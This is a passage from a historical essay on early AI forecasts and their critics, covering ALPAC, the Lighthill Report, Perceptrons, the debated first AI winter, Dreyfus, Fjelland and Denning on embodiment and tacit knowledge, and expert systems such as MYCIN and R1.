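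The forecast that useful machine translation would not come soon was a good one. The Air Force replaced its system with a better one, Systran, in 1970, and the European Commission adopted Systran a few years later, but people still had to correct much of the output. From 1977 a Canadian program called Météo translated weather bulletins well, helped by their tiny vocabulary. Programs could not translate general text well until they learned from large collections of existing translations, first by statistics and then, from about 2016, with neural networks. In 2025 and 2026 language models were translating ordinary scientific prose between major languages well enough to be read uncorrected, which meets the committee's definition. The progress Yngve expected "some day" took about fifty years. Translators still check work where a mistake could have serious consequences.

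The committee was worse at judging demand. It had dismissed one sign of unmet need by remarking that "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". When machine translation became free, people used it for web pages, menus and messages that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

### Lighthill's argument

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an independent view of AI. He had no background in the field and spent two months on his survey. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) published it with comments by four other scientists.

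Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, was work meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had achieved respectable results, though fewer than their researchers had hoped. He placed category B between them, with the letter standing for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played chess or moved toy blocks. He thought this work had largely failed, and that without it AI was not really a single field.

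His general explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, which is the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Chess provides a simple illustration. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks *d* moves ahead, counting both players' turns, faces about 35^*d* lines of play. At a million positions a second, a full search takes

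- 1.5 seconds for four moves,
- half an hour for six,
- 26 days for eight, and
- 87 years for ten.

A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further ahead in the same time, since 35² is 1,225. This is why Lighthill said that the combinatorial explosion cancelled the benefits of faster computers. He found that programs did well only when programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. He inferred that the intelligence in a chess program belonged to the people who wrote it, and that the machine contributed speed and reliability.

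The most impressive counterexample was Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could hold a typed conversation about a table of toy blocks. Lighthill admired it, but expected the combinatorial explosion to keep the same methods from working on a much wider subject.

### McCarthy and Michie reply

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left out the main subject of AI, which was how to represent information and solve problems, whoever or whatever does the solving. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a human or a computer. Donald Michie, who led the AI group at Edinburgh, similarly objected that Lighthill had treated robots as the purpose of the work, when they were test equipment, like wind tunnels in aerodynamics. Michie also complained that Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers without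 asking for their opinions.

McCarthy objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. Alpha-beta pruning, which Michie listed among the field's achievements, is one such device. Once a program finds a single reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can ignore every other reply to that move. If the program always happens to try the best move first, a ten-move search needs to examine only about 2 × 35⁵ positions. At a million positions a second, this takes less than two minutes instead of 87 years, and the program chooses an equally good move. The explosion was therefore not fatal, as McCarthy argued, but Lighthill was right that it would keep returning, because the growth is still exponential and in practice no program knows in advance which moves are best.

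McCarthy conceded a good deal, criticising colleagues who published programs that did something new without explaining how, and others who thought they had found a general scheme for intelligence and then predicted what computers would soon achieve with it. He also mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs did not improve enough by 1978. The chess master David Levy won that bet by defeating the best program of the day.

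Two of the other commentators were closer to Lighthill's view than the later legend suggests. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with him. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended the middle category, which he renamed "basic" research. But he wrote that much British work on it was about seven years behind work in American laboratories.

### Which of Lighthill's expectations held

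Lighthill looked 25 years ahead, to about 1997. His most important expectation concerned general systems that could learn and organise a large body of knowledge for themselves. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect such systems in the twentieth century, and the evidence left him wholly discouraged about general-purpose programs. He was right, and his forecast was more accurate than those of respected scientists who had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

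Lighthill was less reliable about particular tasks. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Within his 25-year forecast period, American banks had machines that read handwritten amounts on cheques, and shops sold dictation software for continuous speech. He was assessing the state of the art in 1972, but a research council that took his assessments as forecasts would have been misled. Both successes relied on programs that learned from examples. Lighthill had considered learning, but thought that for speech it would work only with a very small vocabulary, such as the ten digits.

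Lighthill also predicted that AI would split, as automation moved closer to engineering and brain modelling moved closer to biology. Researchers did specialise, but they kept the name AI and founded an American association for the field in 1979.

Lighthill also expected robot-building to lose prestige and, as a result, funding. This forecast is hard to score, and it earns him little credit for foresight, because he was writing for the body that supplied the funding and helped to bring about what he predicted. According to the historical overview that accompanies Lighthill and colleagues, his survey caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the Science Research Council, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but Britain's next major effort began only with a review in 1982, which led to a share of the Alvey Programme, a national computing initiative.

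### Perceptrons and the American cuts

In the United States, popular accounts add a book to the list of causes. *Perceptrons*, which Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published in 1969, contains proofs about what the simplest neural networks cannot do. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should fire only when exactly one of them is 1. It must stay silent when both are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so both weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, must exceed θ. But then

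*w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ ≥ θ,

and it also fires when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights avoids this. Minsky and Papert proved much more general versions. For instance, a perceptron may have preliminary detectors that each examine part of an image, but to tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even, at least one detector has to look at the entire image.

The proofs do not apply to networks with further trainable layers. Three units can solve the two-input problem: one fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are, and the third fires if the first does and the second does not. Researchers knew this in 1969 but had no good way of training such a network until backpropagation caught on in the 1980s. Minsky and Papert also predicted, from intuition rather than proof, that extending perceptrons to many layers would prove sterile, and they were wrong.

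The book probably did discourage work on neural networks. It cannot explain a slump in AI generally, because most of the money was going to the rival symbolic approach, which Minsky himself favoured.

Most of that money came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, without formal competition between applicants and without requiring specific results. Congress attached the Mansfield Amendment to the military budget for 1970, barring the Defense Department from paying for research with no direct military purpose. Haigh writes that Congress explicitly imposed such a restriction on ARPA in 1973. Legislators worried, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over university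 research. The agency, renamed DARPA (the D is for "Defense"), then had to justify its grants in military terms and attached more conditions to them.

DARPA also ended a five-year programme on speech recognition in 1976 and did not fund the large follow-up that researchers had wanted, even though the programme had just met its agreed main target. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system could recognise sentences from a vocabulary of about a thousand words, but only within a very restricted grammar.

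### Was there a first winter?

The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, when researchers used it to warn of a coming crash. Online summaries now usually date the first AI winter from 1974 to 1980, but Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counts most of that period as part of a boom from roughly 1975 to 1985.

Haigh cites membership figures for the special interest group for AI in the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, or one in eleven of the association's members. He also notes that books used the term "artificial intelligence" more and more often through the 1970s. He concludes that the field grew steadily and that the real winter followed the collapse of the market for expert systems in the late 1980s. In an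 interview summarised by TWiT, a podcast network, he allowed for a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

Membership is cheap and measures interest rather than research budgets, so these figures do not rule out a serious loss of funding. But they make a general collapse hard to believe. Most likely, a few famous laboratories had a bad decade while AI spread to many other places. People from those laboratories were also the most likely to write memoirs, which would help explain why their experience came to be seen as that of the whole field.

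The evidence that missed forecasts caused the cuts is mixed. It is strongest for Britain, where Lighthill explicitly compared old predictions with results. But Haigh says that the council commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, officials already wanted to make the cut, and the disappointments gave them an argument for it. ALPAC's members were unimpressed by ten years of promises, but they gave at least as much weight to the low cost of human translators. The American law of 1973 had little to do with AI.

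The timing also doesn't fit missed forecasts as the only cause of the cuts. Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions expired in 1967, but their university, Carnegie Mellon, was still receiving substantial ARPA funding in the 1970s. Missed forecasts probably made AI easier to attack when sponsors had other reasons to cut spending, especially since the field had few commercial products and depended on a handful of funders.

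A funding cut is weak evidence about whether a goal is feasible. A sensible official in 1966 would have stopped paying for machine translation whether it was impossible or fifty years away, because no budget he was likely to see would have produced useful translations in either case. The cut was still evidence against success within a few years, because the committee had tested the programs' output. The restrictions on ARPA are weaker evidence even on that point, because Congress had not examined any programs.

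## Hubert Dreyfus's objection that computers lack a body and a world

ALPAC and Lighthill judged AI mainly by its results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought the poor results came from a mistake about how people think. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that employed some of the early AI researchers, hired him as a consultant in 1964. His resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to the alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, recounts that the leaders of RAND's AI project called the paper nonsense and wanted it kept private. The paper became the most requested report in RAND's history.

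Dreyfus's 1965 paper hardly mentions bodies, although readers remember him for saying that computers lack one. In a footnote, he raises the idea that intelligence might depend on having a body, credits it to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and declines to defend it. His argument in the paper is about how what people do when they think differs from what the programs of the day did.

### Four abilities that the programs lacked

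Dreyfus saw the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty across AI. In 1960, for example, Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines were not doing so by 1963. Dreyfus looked at four branches of the field and argued that in each, people avoid the difficulty by using an ability that the programs lacked.

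In chess the ability is *fringe consciousness*. Newell and Simon had recorded a player thinking aloud, who began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed the rook. Newell and Simon estimated that a player examines fewer than 100 positions before a move, too few to have checked every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board make one area look promising without the player attending to any of them. He compared this to a clock whose ticking people notice only when it stops. Simon answered that the player searches unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious search were fast and accurate, nobody would switch to the slow conscious kind, and if it were poor, a conscious version of it would be no better. But he overlooked that a rough, fast process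 and a careful, slow one can work well together.

In problem solving, people *tell the essential from the inessential*. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned its proofs in logic by first ignoring minor details. The programmers had already sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus said this sorting was the part that took insight. A second program could do the sorting only if somebody had told it what mattered for sorting, and so on without end. Ryle's chess player faces the same regress, because he needs a maxim for applying his maxims.

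In language, people show *tolerance of ambiguity*. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow physicist at a bomb test, but neither listener needs an exact distance. Dreyfus borrowed a harder example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, in which a child is looking for his toy box and "the box was in the pen". Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, and that supplying a computer with an encyclopedia of such facts was "utterly chimerical". Dreyfus added that each word's meaning depends on the other words around it, whose meanings are equally unsettled, so a program that must fix every meaning before it can fix any faces a circular task.

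The last ability, *perspicuous grouping*, combines the other three. People can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, although there may be no list of features that all Cézannes share.

### Relevance and the frame problem

These examples reflect a general difficulty about relevance, which Dreyfus illustrated with a bet on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past form are usually enough to decide the bet, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes lose to a person who had noticed one that mattered.

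In 1969 McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes named a related difficulty the *frame problem*. Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee from the kitchen to a desk. A person knows without thinking that the coffee comes along, that the kitchen walls keep their colour and that the fridge stays where it is. A program that reasons in formal logic cannot conclude any of this unless somebody has written it down. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts that an action might change, a naive programmer would need up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them to record that an action leaves a fact unchanged. By the early 1990s logicians had found compact ways to write such statements, roughly by assuming that nothing changes unless a rule specifies the change.

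Philosophers use the same name for the wider problem of knowing what deserves attention, which this shortcut does not solve. The mug's arrival matters for the laptop on the desk, especially if the desk wobbles, but not for the stapler. Dreyfus described this problem before it had a name.

Dreyfus also explained why small successes did not impress him. Two editors of an AI anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. This mistake became known as the *first-step fallacy*. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that explains it as assuming that success with a simple system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine. The label is easy to misuse, because some small successes do lead to the larger goal, as the Wright brothers' short flights led to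 airliners. To apply it, a critic needs separate evidence that the next stage requires a different method. Dreyfus meant his four abilities to provide that evidence.

### Four assumptions and a body

The 1965 paper attacks one assumption, that all thinking breaks down into simple, definite operations. Seven years later Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, divided the target into four:

- *biological*: the brain works with something like on–off switches;
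- *psychological*: the mind applies rules to separate pieces of information, whether or not people are aware of it;
- *epistemological*: formal rules can describe everything people do intelligently, and a machine can use those rules to do it too;
- *ontological*: everything relevant to intelligence can be broken down into facts that make sense on their own, without a context.

Only the last two matter for a forecast of what machines will do, since a computer might get the same results in its own way. Dreyfus conceded in 1965 that his case against unconscious rules left this possibility open.

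In the 1972 book, Dreyfus also gave the positive account that the paper had left out. He argued that people do not need to search through facts for the relevant ones because they are already in a situation that matters to them. Their bodies limit what they can reach, and their needs make some things worth reaching for. He took much of this from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. As Fjelland explains Heidegger's view, people can have the concept of a hammer or a chair only because they grew up in a culture where they handle such things. Dreyfus did not conclude that intelligent machines were impossible, but in *Mind Over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, he held that they would need human-like bodies and an upbringing in a society more or less like ours.

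### The chess game and Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who co-wrote *Perceptrons*, gave the longest early answer in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). It describes a game he arranged in 1967 between Dreyfus and a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's words, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

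He was right about that sentence, which is in the present tense and goes on to joke that Simon's deadline for a computer champion was only two years away. He also had not said that computers would never play chess well. Because chess is finite, he called his objection to computer chess a practical one, and he wrote that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get.

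But the same paper contains incorrect forecasts about chess. Dreyfus put the game in a class of activities where digital computers could have only slight success, and wrote that significant developments there "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary digital computer. Dreyfus also wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If it did, Dreyfus's method had misled him within two years. If it did not, because it merely played decent tournament chess, then Dreyfus had no grounds for calling researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary people. Dreyfus was more accurate in a rarely quoted prediction that a human player who could leave the calculation to a machine would be formidable. In tournaments of the 2000s that allowed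 such teams, they beat programs playing alone.

Papert's memo is often abusive, but three of its objections are good. Dreyfus ignored the size of computers, and Papert joked that his theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus also held the machine to a superhuman standard in the horse-race example, since most bettors know nothing about the horse's allergies either. And when one method failed, he tended to conclude that no method could work.

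Dreyfus thought a program could play good checkers by exploring every possibility up to twenty moves ahead, but that chess required human judgment. Papert put the number of legal moves at about 7 in a typical checkers position and 30 in chess. Even in checkers, looking twenty moves ahead would mean examining 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, lines of play, which would take some 2,500 years at a million a second. Checkers programs therefore also had to search selectively, and the two games differed in degree. Thirty years later Deep Blue won at chess with a selective search and far more computing power, roughly as one would expect from Papert's argument.

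Computers became millions of times faster between 1965 and 2005, but programs with hand-written rules still could not translate ordinary text reliably. More computing power did not solve the problem because, as Dreyfus had said, the programs lacked a body and a world.

### Scoring symbolic AI and digital computers separately

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and gave a forecast for each, which makes his paper easier to score than most philosophical critiques.

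| Area | His examples | Forecast for digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | word-by-word dictionaries, memory games | success | Success |
| Simple formal systems | noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | success | Success |
| Complex formal systems | chess, go, hard theorems | slight success | Computers beat the best players at chess in 1997 and at go in 2016 |
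| Everyday, informal activity | riddles, translation, recognising distorted patterns | none | Hand-written rules made little progress; trained networks now do all three |

The last row contains two claims. One is that nobody would get a symbolic AI program to handle everyday language or perception by writing down rules and facts. This has held up for sixty years. Specialists also turned out to be poor at stating their rules, which was a problem for the expert systems of the 1980s. Muehlhauser had expected to side with those who thought Dreyfus ill-informed, but after reading the paper he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered it, and had often misrepresented it when they did. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in their study of famous predictions, were impressed that Dreyfus,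 an outsider to computing, had seen how much trouble ambiguity and context would cause. They also thought he was right to expect the pattern of early success followed by disappointment to continue, but faulted him for pushing his conclusions to extremes.

A reader of Armstrong's online summary objected that the study had picked Dreyfus because he turned out to be partly right. The objection is a fair warning against trusting outside critics in general. For example, the librarian Mortimer Taube published an attack on AI in 1961 that relied partly on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, and Muehlhauser found it so unpersuasive that he stopped reading after four chapters. But the objection does not affect whether Dreyfus's own reasons were good, which anyone can check against the paper.

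The other claim is that no digital computer would handle everyday language or perception, however people programmed it. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more kindly, and thinks "digital computer" in the paper often means one programmed by symbolic methods. Some passages fit that reading, but in others Dreyfus considered two alternatives to symbolic programming and rejected both. He wrote that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but that nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. The second alternative was learning. Dreyfus agreed with Bar-Hillel that a machine would translate well only if it learned about the world, but he thought learning a language already required the human abilities he had listed, so learning could not make up for the lack of them. He put his long-term hopes in "non-digital automata".

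This claim was wrong. Language models run on digital chips and did not need the equations of the brain, and they acquired much of what Dreyfus thought a learner had to start with. They also avoid his circle of word meanings. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. At each of many layers, it calculates how much each preceding word bears on the current one and adjusts the current word's numbers accordingly. No meaning has to be final before the model starts on the others. Training sets the numbers that determine which words are relevant to which, so nobody has to write this down.

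Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen is now too famous to be a good test, because language models have probably been trained on discussions of it. Better evidence comes from sentences that researchers wrote as tests, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. By 2019 programs got about 90 per cent of a standard set of these right, partly by exploiting accidental clues in the wording. In 2025 and 2026 language models routinely resolved such ambiguities in everyday use.

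Later chess programs bear on Dreyfus's argument about fringe consciousness. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned by playing against itself, examined fewer than 100,000, because it used a trained network to pick out promising moves. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, go through Dreyfus's list and credit AlphaZero with telling essential features from inessential ones, but acknowledge that it still examines far more positions than an expert does. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind removed the search altogether. They trained a network to estimate the value of each legal move without looking further ahead, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games. The network learned from the evaluations of a program that does search, but it plays without searching, which is close to the ability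 that Dreyfus said a digital computer could not have.

The record also bears on the epistemological assumption. Where a trained network matches people at a task, its parameters are a formal description of how to do it, although nobody can read them. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that even an approximate description of human behaviour in digital terms seemed unlikely.

### Dreyfus on neural networks

Dreyfus wrote a long introduction to the 1992 edition of his book, now called *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He regarded symbolic AI as finished and took neural networks more seriously, since they learn from examples and need no list of facts. His new objection was that a network might not generalise as people do, because any set of examples fits infinitely many rules. For instance, the formula 2*n* + *k*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) gives 2, 4, 6 for *n* = 1, 2, 3 whatever *k* is, but the next number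 is 8 if *k* is 0 and 14 if *k* is 1. To continue the series as people would, a network has to share their sense of which continuations are sensible. Dreyfus thought that a network learning from its own experience could share this sense only if it also had human needs and a human-like body.

The first part of this argument still applies to trained networks. Training data always fit more than one generalisation, and networks sometimes learn a strange one. Fjelland's example is a program that told huskies from wolves with 90 per cent accuracy, apparently by detecting snow in the background. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the researchers who built the program in 2016 deliberately trained it on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, to see whether people would spot the fault. But many other networks have learned similar shortcuts by accident.

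The doubtful step in Dreyfus's argument is the one from shared judgment to a shared body. It would be wrong if a system with no body or needs could handle unfamiliar everyday situations as sensibly as people do. By 2026 language models had gone a long way towards doing this in writing. Someone can describe a quarrel between neighbours that has never appeared in print and get advice that most people would find sensible. The models learned what matters to people from text by people who have bodies and needs, and then from human ratings of their answers, rather than from experience of their own. Dreyfus could reply that this judgment is borrowed, and that he was talking about machines that learn for themselves. That is a fair reading of what he wrote, but it makes the objection much less useful for forecasting, because developers can train their systems on human text and ratings.

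### Fjelland: computers are not in the world

Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, revived Dreyfus's argument in 2020 and updated it to take account of deep learning. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had shown that computers can handle tacit knowledge. But he thought this applied only to idealised worlds such as board games. He held that computers cannot have general intelligence as long as they "do not grow up, belong to a culture, and act in the world".

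His most definite argument concerns cause and effect. People constantly ask what would happen if they did something, while networks learn correlations, and a correlation has no direction. The probability of seeing *x* and *y* together can be written in two ways,

*P*(*x*)*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*)*P*(*x* | *y*),

and however many pairs a network observes, these numbers alone cannot tell it whether *x* causes *y* or the reverse. To find out, somebody has to change one and see what happens to the other. Fjelland's example is the physician John Snow, who suspected that polluted water was spreading cholera in London around 1850. Households supplied by one water company had 315 deaths per 10,000, against 37 for a company with a cleaner source. Snow then had a suspect pump put out of action. Fjelland concludes that computers cannot answer causal questions, because they cannot intervene in the world.

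The mathematical point holds however much a model trains on bare observations. But text also contains reports of what happened when people intervened. Almost everybody who knows that dirty water spreads cholera learned it by reading or being told, rather than by experiment, and a language model can learn it the same way. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified the cause in 97 per cent of a standard set of paired quantities, such as altitude and temperature. The model may have seen some of the answers in training, so the score is stronger evidence of its causal knowledge than of its ability to discover causes.

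Computers can also now intervene. In 2025 and 2026, programmers routinely let language models change a line of code, run the program, check whether the fault was gone, and try again if it wasn't. This is an experiment in the sense Fjelland requires, although it takes place inside a computer.

Fjelland also claimed that computers cannot pass the Turing test because they are not in the world. His evidence was a chat with Mitsuku, a program that had won an annual chatbot contest five times. It correctly said whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands, and called the question dumb, but it could not explain why. Fjelland wrote that any child could. But Mitsuku relied on hand-written rules, so its failure was evidence about symbolic AI, which Dreyfus had already covered, and not about the trained networks that Fjelland was arguing against. The journal accepted his paper on 7 May 2020, three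 weeks before OpenAI published its description of the language model GPT-3. Five years later, GPT-4.5 passed the three-player test. A longer test with expert judges would be harder than those five-minute games, but Fjelland had set no such conditions, and Mitsuku was recognizable as a program within a few lines.

Dreyfus's general thesis remains unrefuted, since no computer can yet do the full range of intellectual work. A system that could do so without having grown up among people or lived in a body would refute it. But the two specific predictions he drew from the thesis failed, which is a reason to trust it less. If not being in the world prevents general intelligence, it should have prevented at least some of the things he said it would.

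### Denning: what nobody can encode

Peter Denning, an American computer scientist, makes a similar case in *Turing's Mistake* (2026). His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, sets out what he calls the representation problem: a computer can work only on what is encoded in physical form, and tacit knowledge resists encoding, so machines cannot have it. Denning lists five kinds of tacit knowledge: common sense, dealings with other people and the surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. He predicts that larger language models will not acquire culture or achieve the aim of the Turing test, which he takes to be machine thought indistinguishable from human thought.

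His strongest evidence is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to record common sense in a database of facts. After forty years it had 25 million entries, which Denning says were still not enough to make expert systems into experts. This is good evidence for Dreyfus's claim about symbolic AI, but it isn't evidence about systems that learn, because Cyc's staff had to state each fact, while a language model's developers don't have to.

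The argument relies on two meanings of "encode". A violinist cannot encode her skill in the sense of putting it into words. But a recording encodes her sound, and sensors can encode the movement of her arm, without anybody describing either. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which people will not understand. If so, a machine can store knowledge that nobody has stated, and the need for physical encoding is not in itself a barrier.

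Training does not rule out a narrower premise, that some of what people know leaves no trace in any data a machine could learn from. Denning's example is how it feels to play beautiful music. No performance by a machine could refute the premise, because a robot that moved an audience to tears might still feel nothing. But the premise does not help forecast human-level AI either, because such a forecast depends on what machines can do.

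Denning's claim about culture is easier to test. Long, unscripted conversations would refute it if members of a culture could not tell that a model was an outsider. The 2025 Turing test was a short version of this, and its results are mixed for Denning. GPT-4.5 passed only when instructed to play a particular character, so a defender of his argument can say that people had to supply the cultural cues. But the instructions were only text and could not have given the model a body or a childhood. They probably drew out knowledge it already had, which its developers had trained it not to display when they made it behave as an assistant.

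## Expert systems and the knowledge that experts could not state

Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write down everyday understanding as rules. During the 1970s many AI researchers tried instead to write down what specialists know. A doctor who treats blood infections knows a great deal, but about a narrow subject, and much of it is in textbooks. An expert system is a program that applies rules gathered from specialists to problems in their field.

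### How an expert system reached a conclusion

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives a typical rule, one of about 500. It applies when an organism

- is Gram-negative, meaning that it does not keep a standard laboratory dye,
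- has the shape of a rod, and
- grows without oxygen.

MYCIN then concludes, with a strength of 0.6, that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). It is not a probability, only a specialist's judgment of how strongly the evidence points. Suppose the doctor is certain about the dye and the shape but only 0.8 sure about the oxygen. The program takes the lowest of the three certainties and multiplies it by the rule's own, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If another rule supports *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.4, that rule removes 0.4 of the remaining doubt:

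0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.69.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked the conditions. If it lacked a fact, it looked for other rules that could supply it, and asked the doctor only when no rule could. The doctor could type "why" to see the rule behind a question. In one sample session, for a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood, MYCIN listed four organisms as likely causes and recommended a single drug for all of them, with a dose based on his weight.

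In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing who or what had produced each plan. They rated MYCIN's plans acceptable 65 per cent of the time, slightly more often than those of any human specialist in the comparison. Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely, but its 500 rules were evidently enough to give good advice on a narrow task.

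### What the interviews missed

Feigenbaum coined the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of turning an expert's knowledge into a program's rules, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. Usually a specialist explained some medical knowledge in English and a programmer rewrote it as code. The work was easier when the program had just made a mistake, because the specialist only had to find a rule that would have prevented it.

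Van Melle acknowledges that putting medical knowledge into rules was one of the hard parts. The team wanted a simple format, and many aspects of medical decisions did not fit it. But specialists soon learned to structure their knowledge for the program, and some felt that doing so had made their decisions more consistent. So people can state more of what they know than they have so far, if somebody gives them a format and a reason to try.

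The rules drawn from experts often left out the knowledge that justified them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traces MYCIN's links between data and diagnoses to knowledge about how diseases work, which the rules omit. For example, a rule can stop a program from giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Unlike a program that has only the rule, a doctor who knows that the drug stains growing teeth can see when to break the rule, such as when a child might otherwise die from an infection.

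The interviewers also relied on a tacit skill. B. Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, said at a 1984 panel discussion that analysing knowledge for a program was hard to teach, and that some people built very interesting systems while others failed with the same tools. The discussion was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

### The boom

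R1, the first commercially successful expert system, worked in a field where most of the knowledge was already explicit. Built by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, it checked orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and worked out which parts each customer needed and how they fitted together. Engineers had designed those parts, so they could look up which cable went with which cabinet. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook estimate that R1 was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988, Digital had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development, and put its savings at about $10 million a year. Sales in the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

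Even R1 took a lot of work to keep up to date, because people had to write each change by hand. Its maintainers reported in 1987 that it had about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year as the company brought out new products.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its planners wanted machines that people could talk to in ordinary language and that would draw logical conclusions quickly by dividing the work among many processors. One target was a translation program with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would do 90 per cent of the translating and leave the rest to people. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation.

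The Japanese project ended in 1992, after spending about $400 million. Its engineers had built working parallel computers, but these could not hold a conversation or translate as the planners had hoped. Translation programs that learned from examples reached roughly that standard only in the late 2010s.

Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement was mostly about useful products, though he found the evidence mixed. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but the rest of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Two years later the same writer said that expert systems had no better claim to intelligence than many conventional programs. Only three of the published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined date from between 1971 and 1992, and none of the three has much to do with expert systems. The main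 exception is the Fifth Generation's talk of intelligent computers. The boom therefore adds little to the record of failed forecasts of human-level AI, although people often count it as one of them.

### A warning about winter

Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist (not the McDermott who built R1), opened the 1984 panel by describing a worst case. In five years, he said, the Pentagon's new AI programme might have collapsed, the Fifth Generation might have led nowhere, and every start-up might have failed. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter". He did not think it very likely, and hoped researchers could prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

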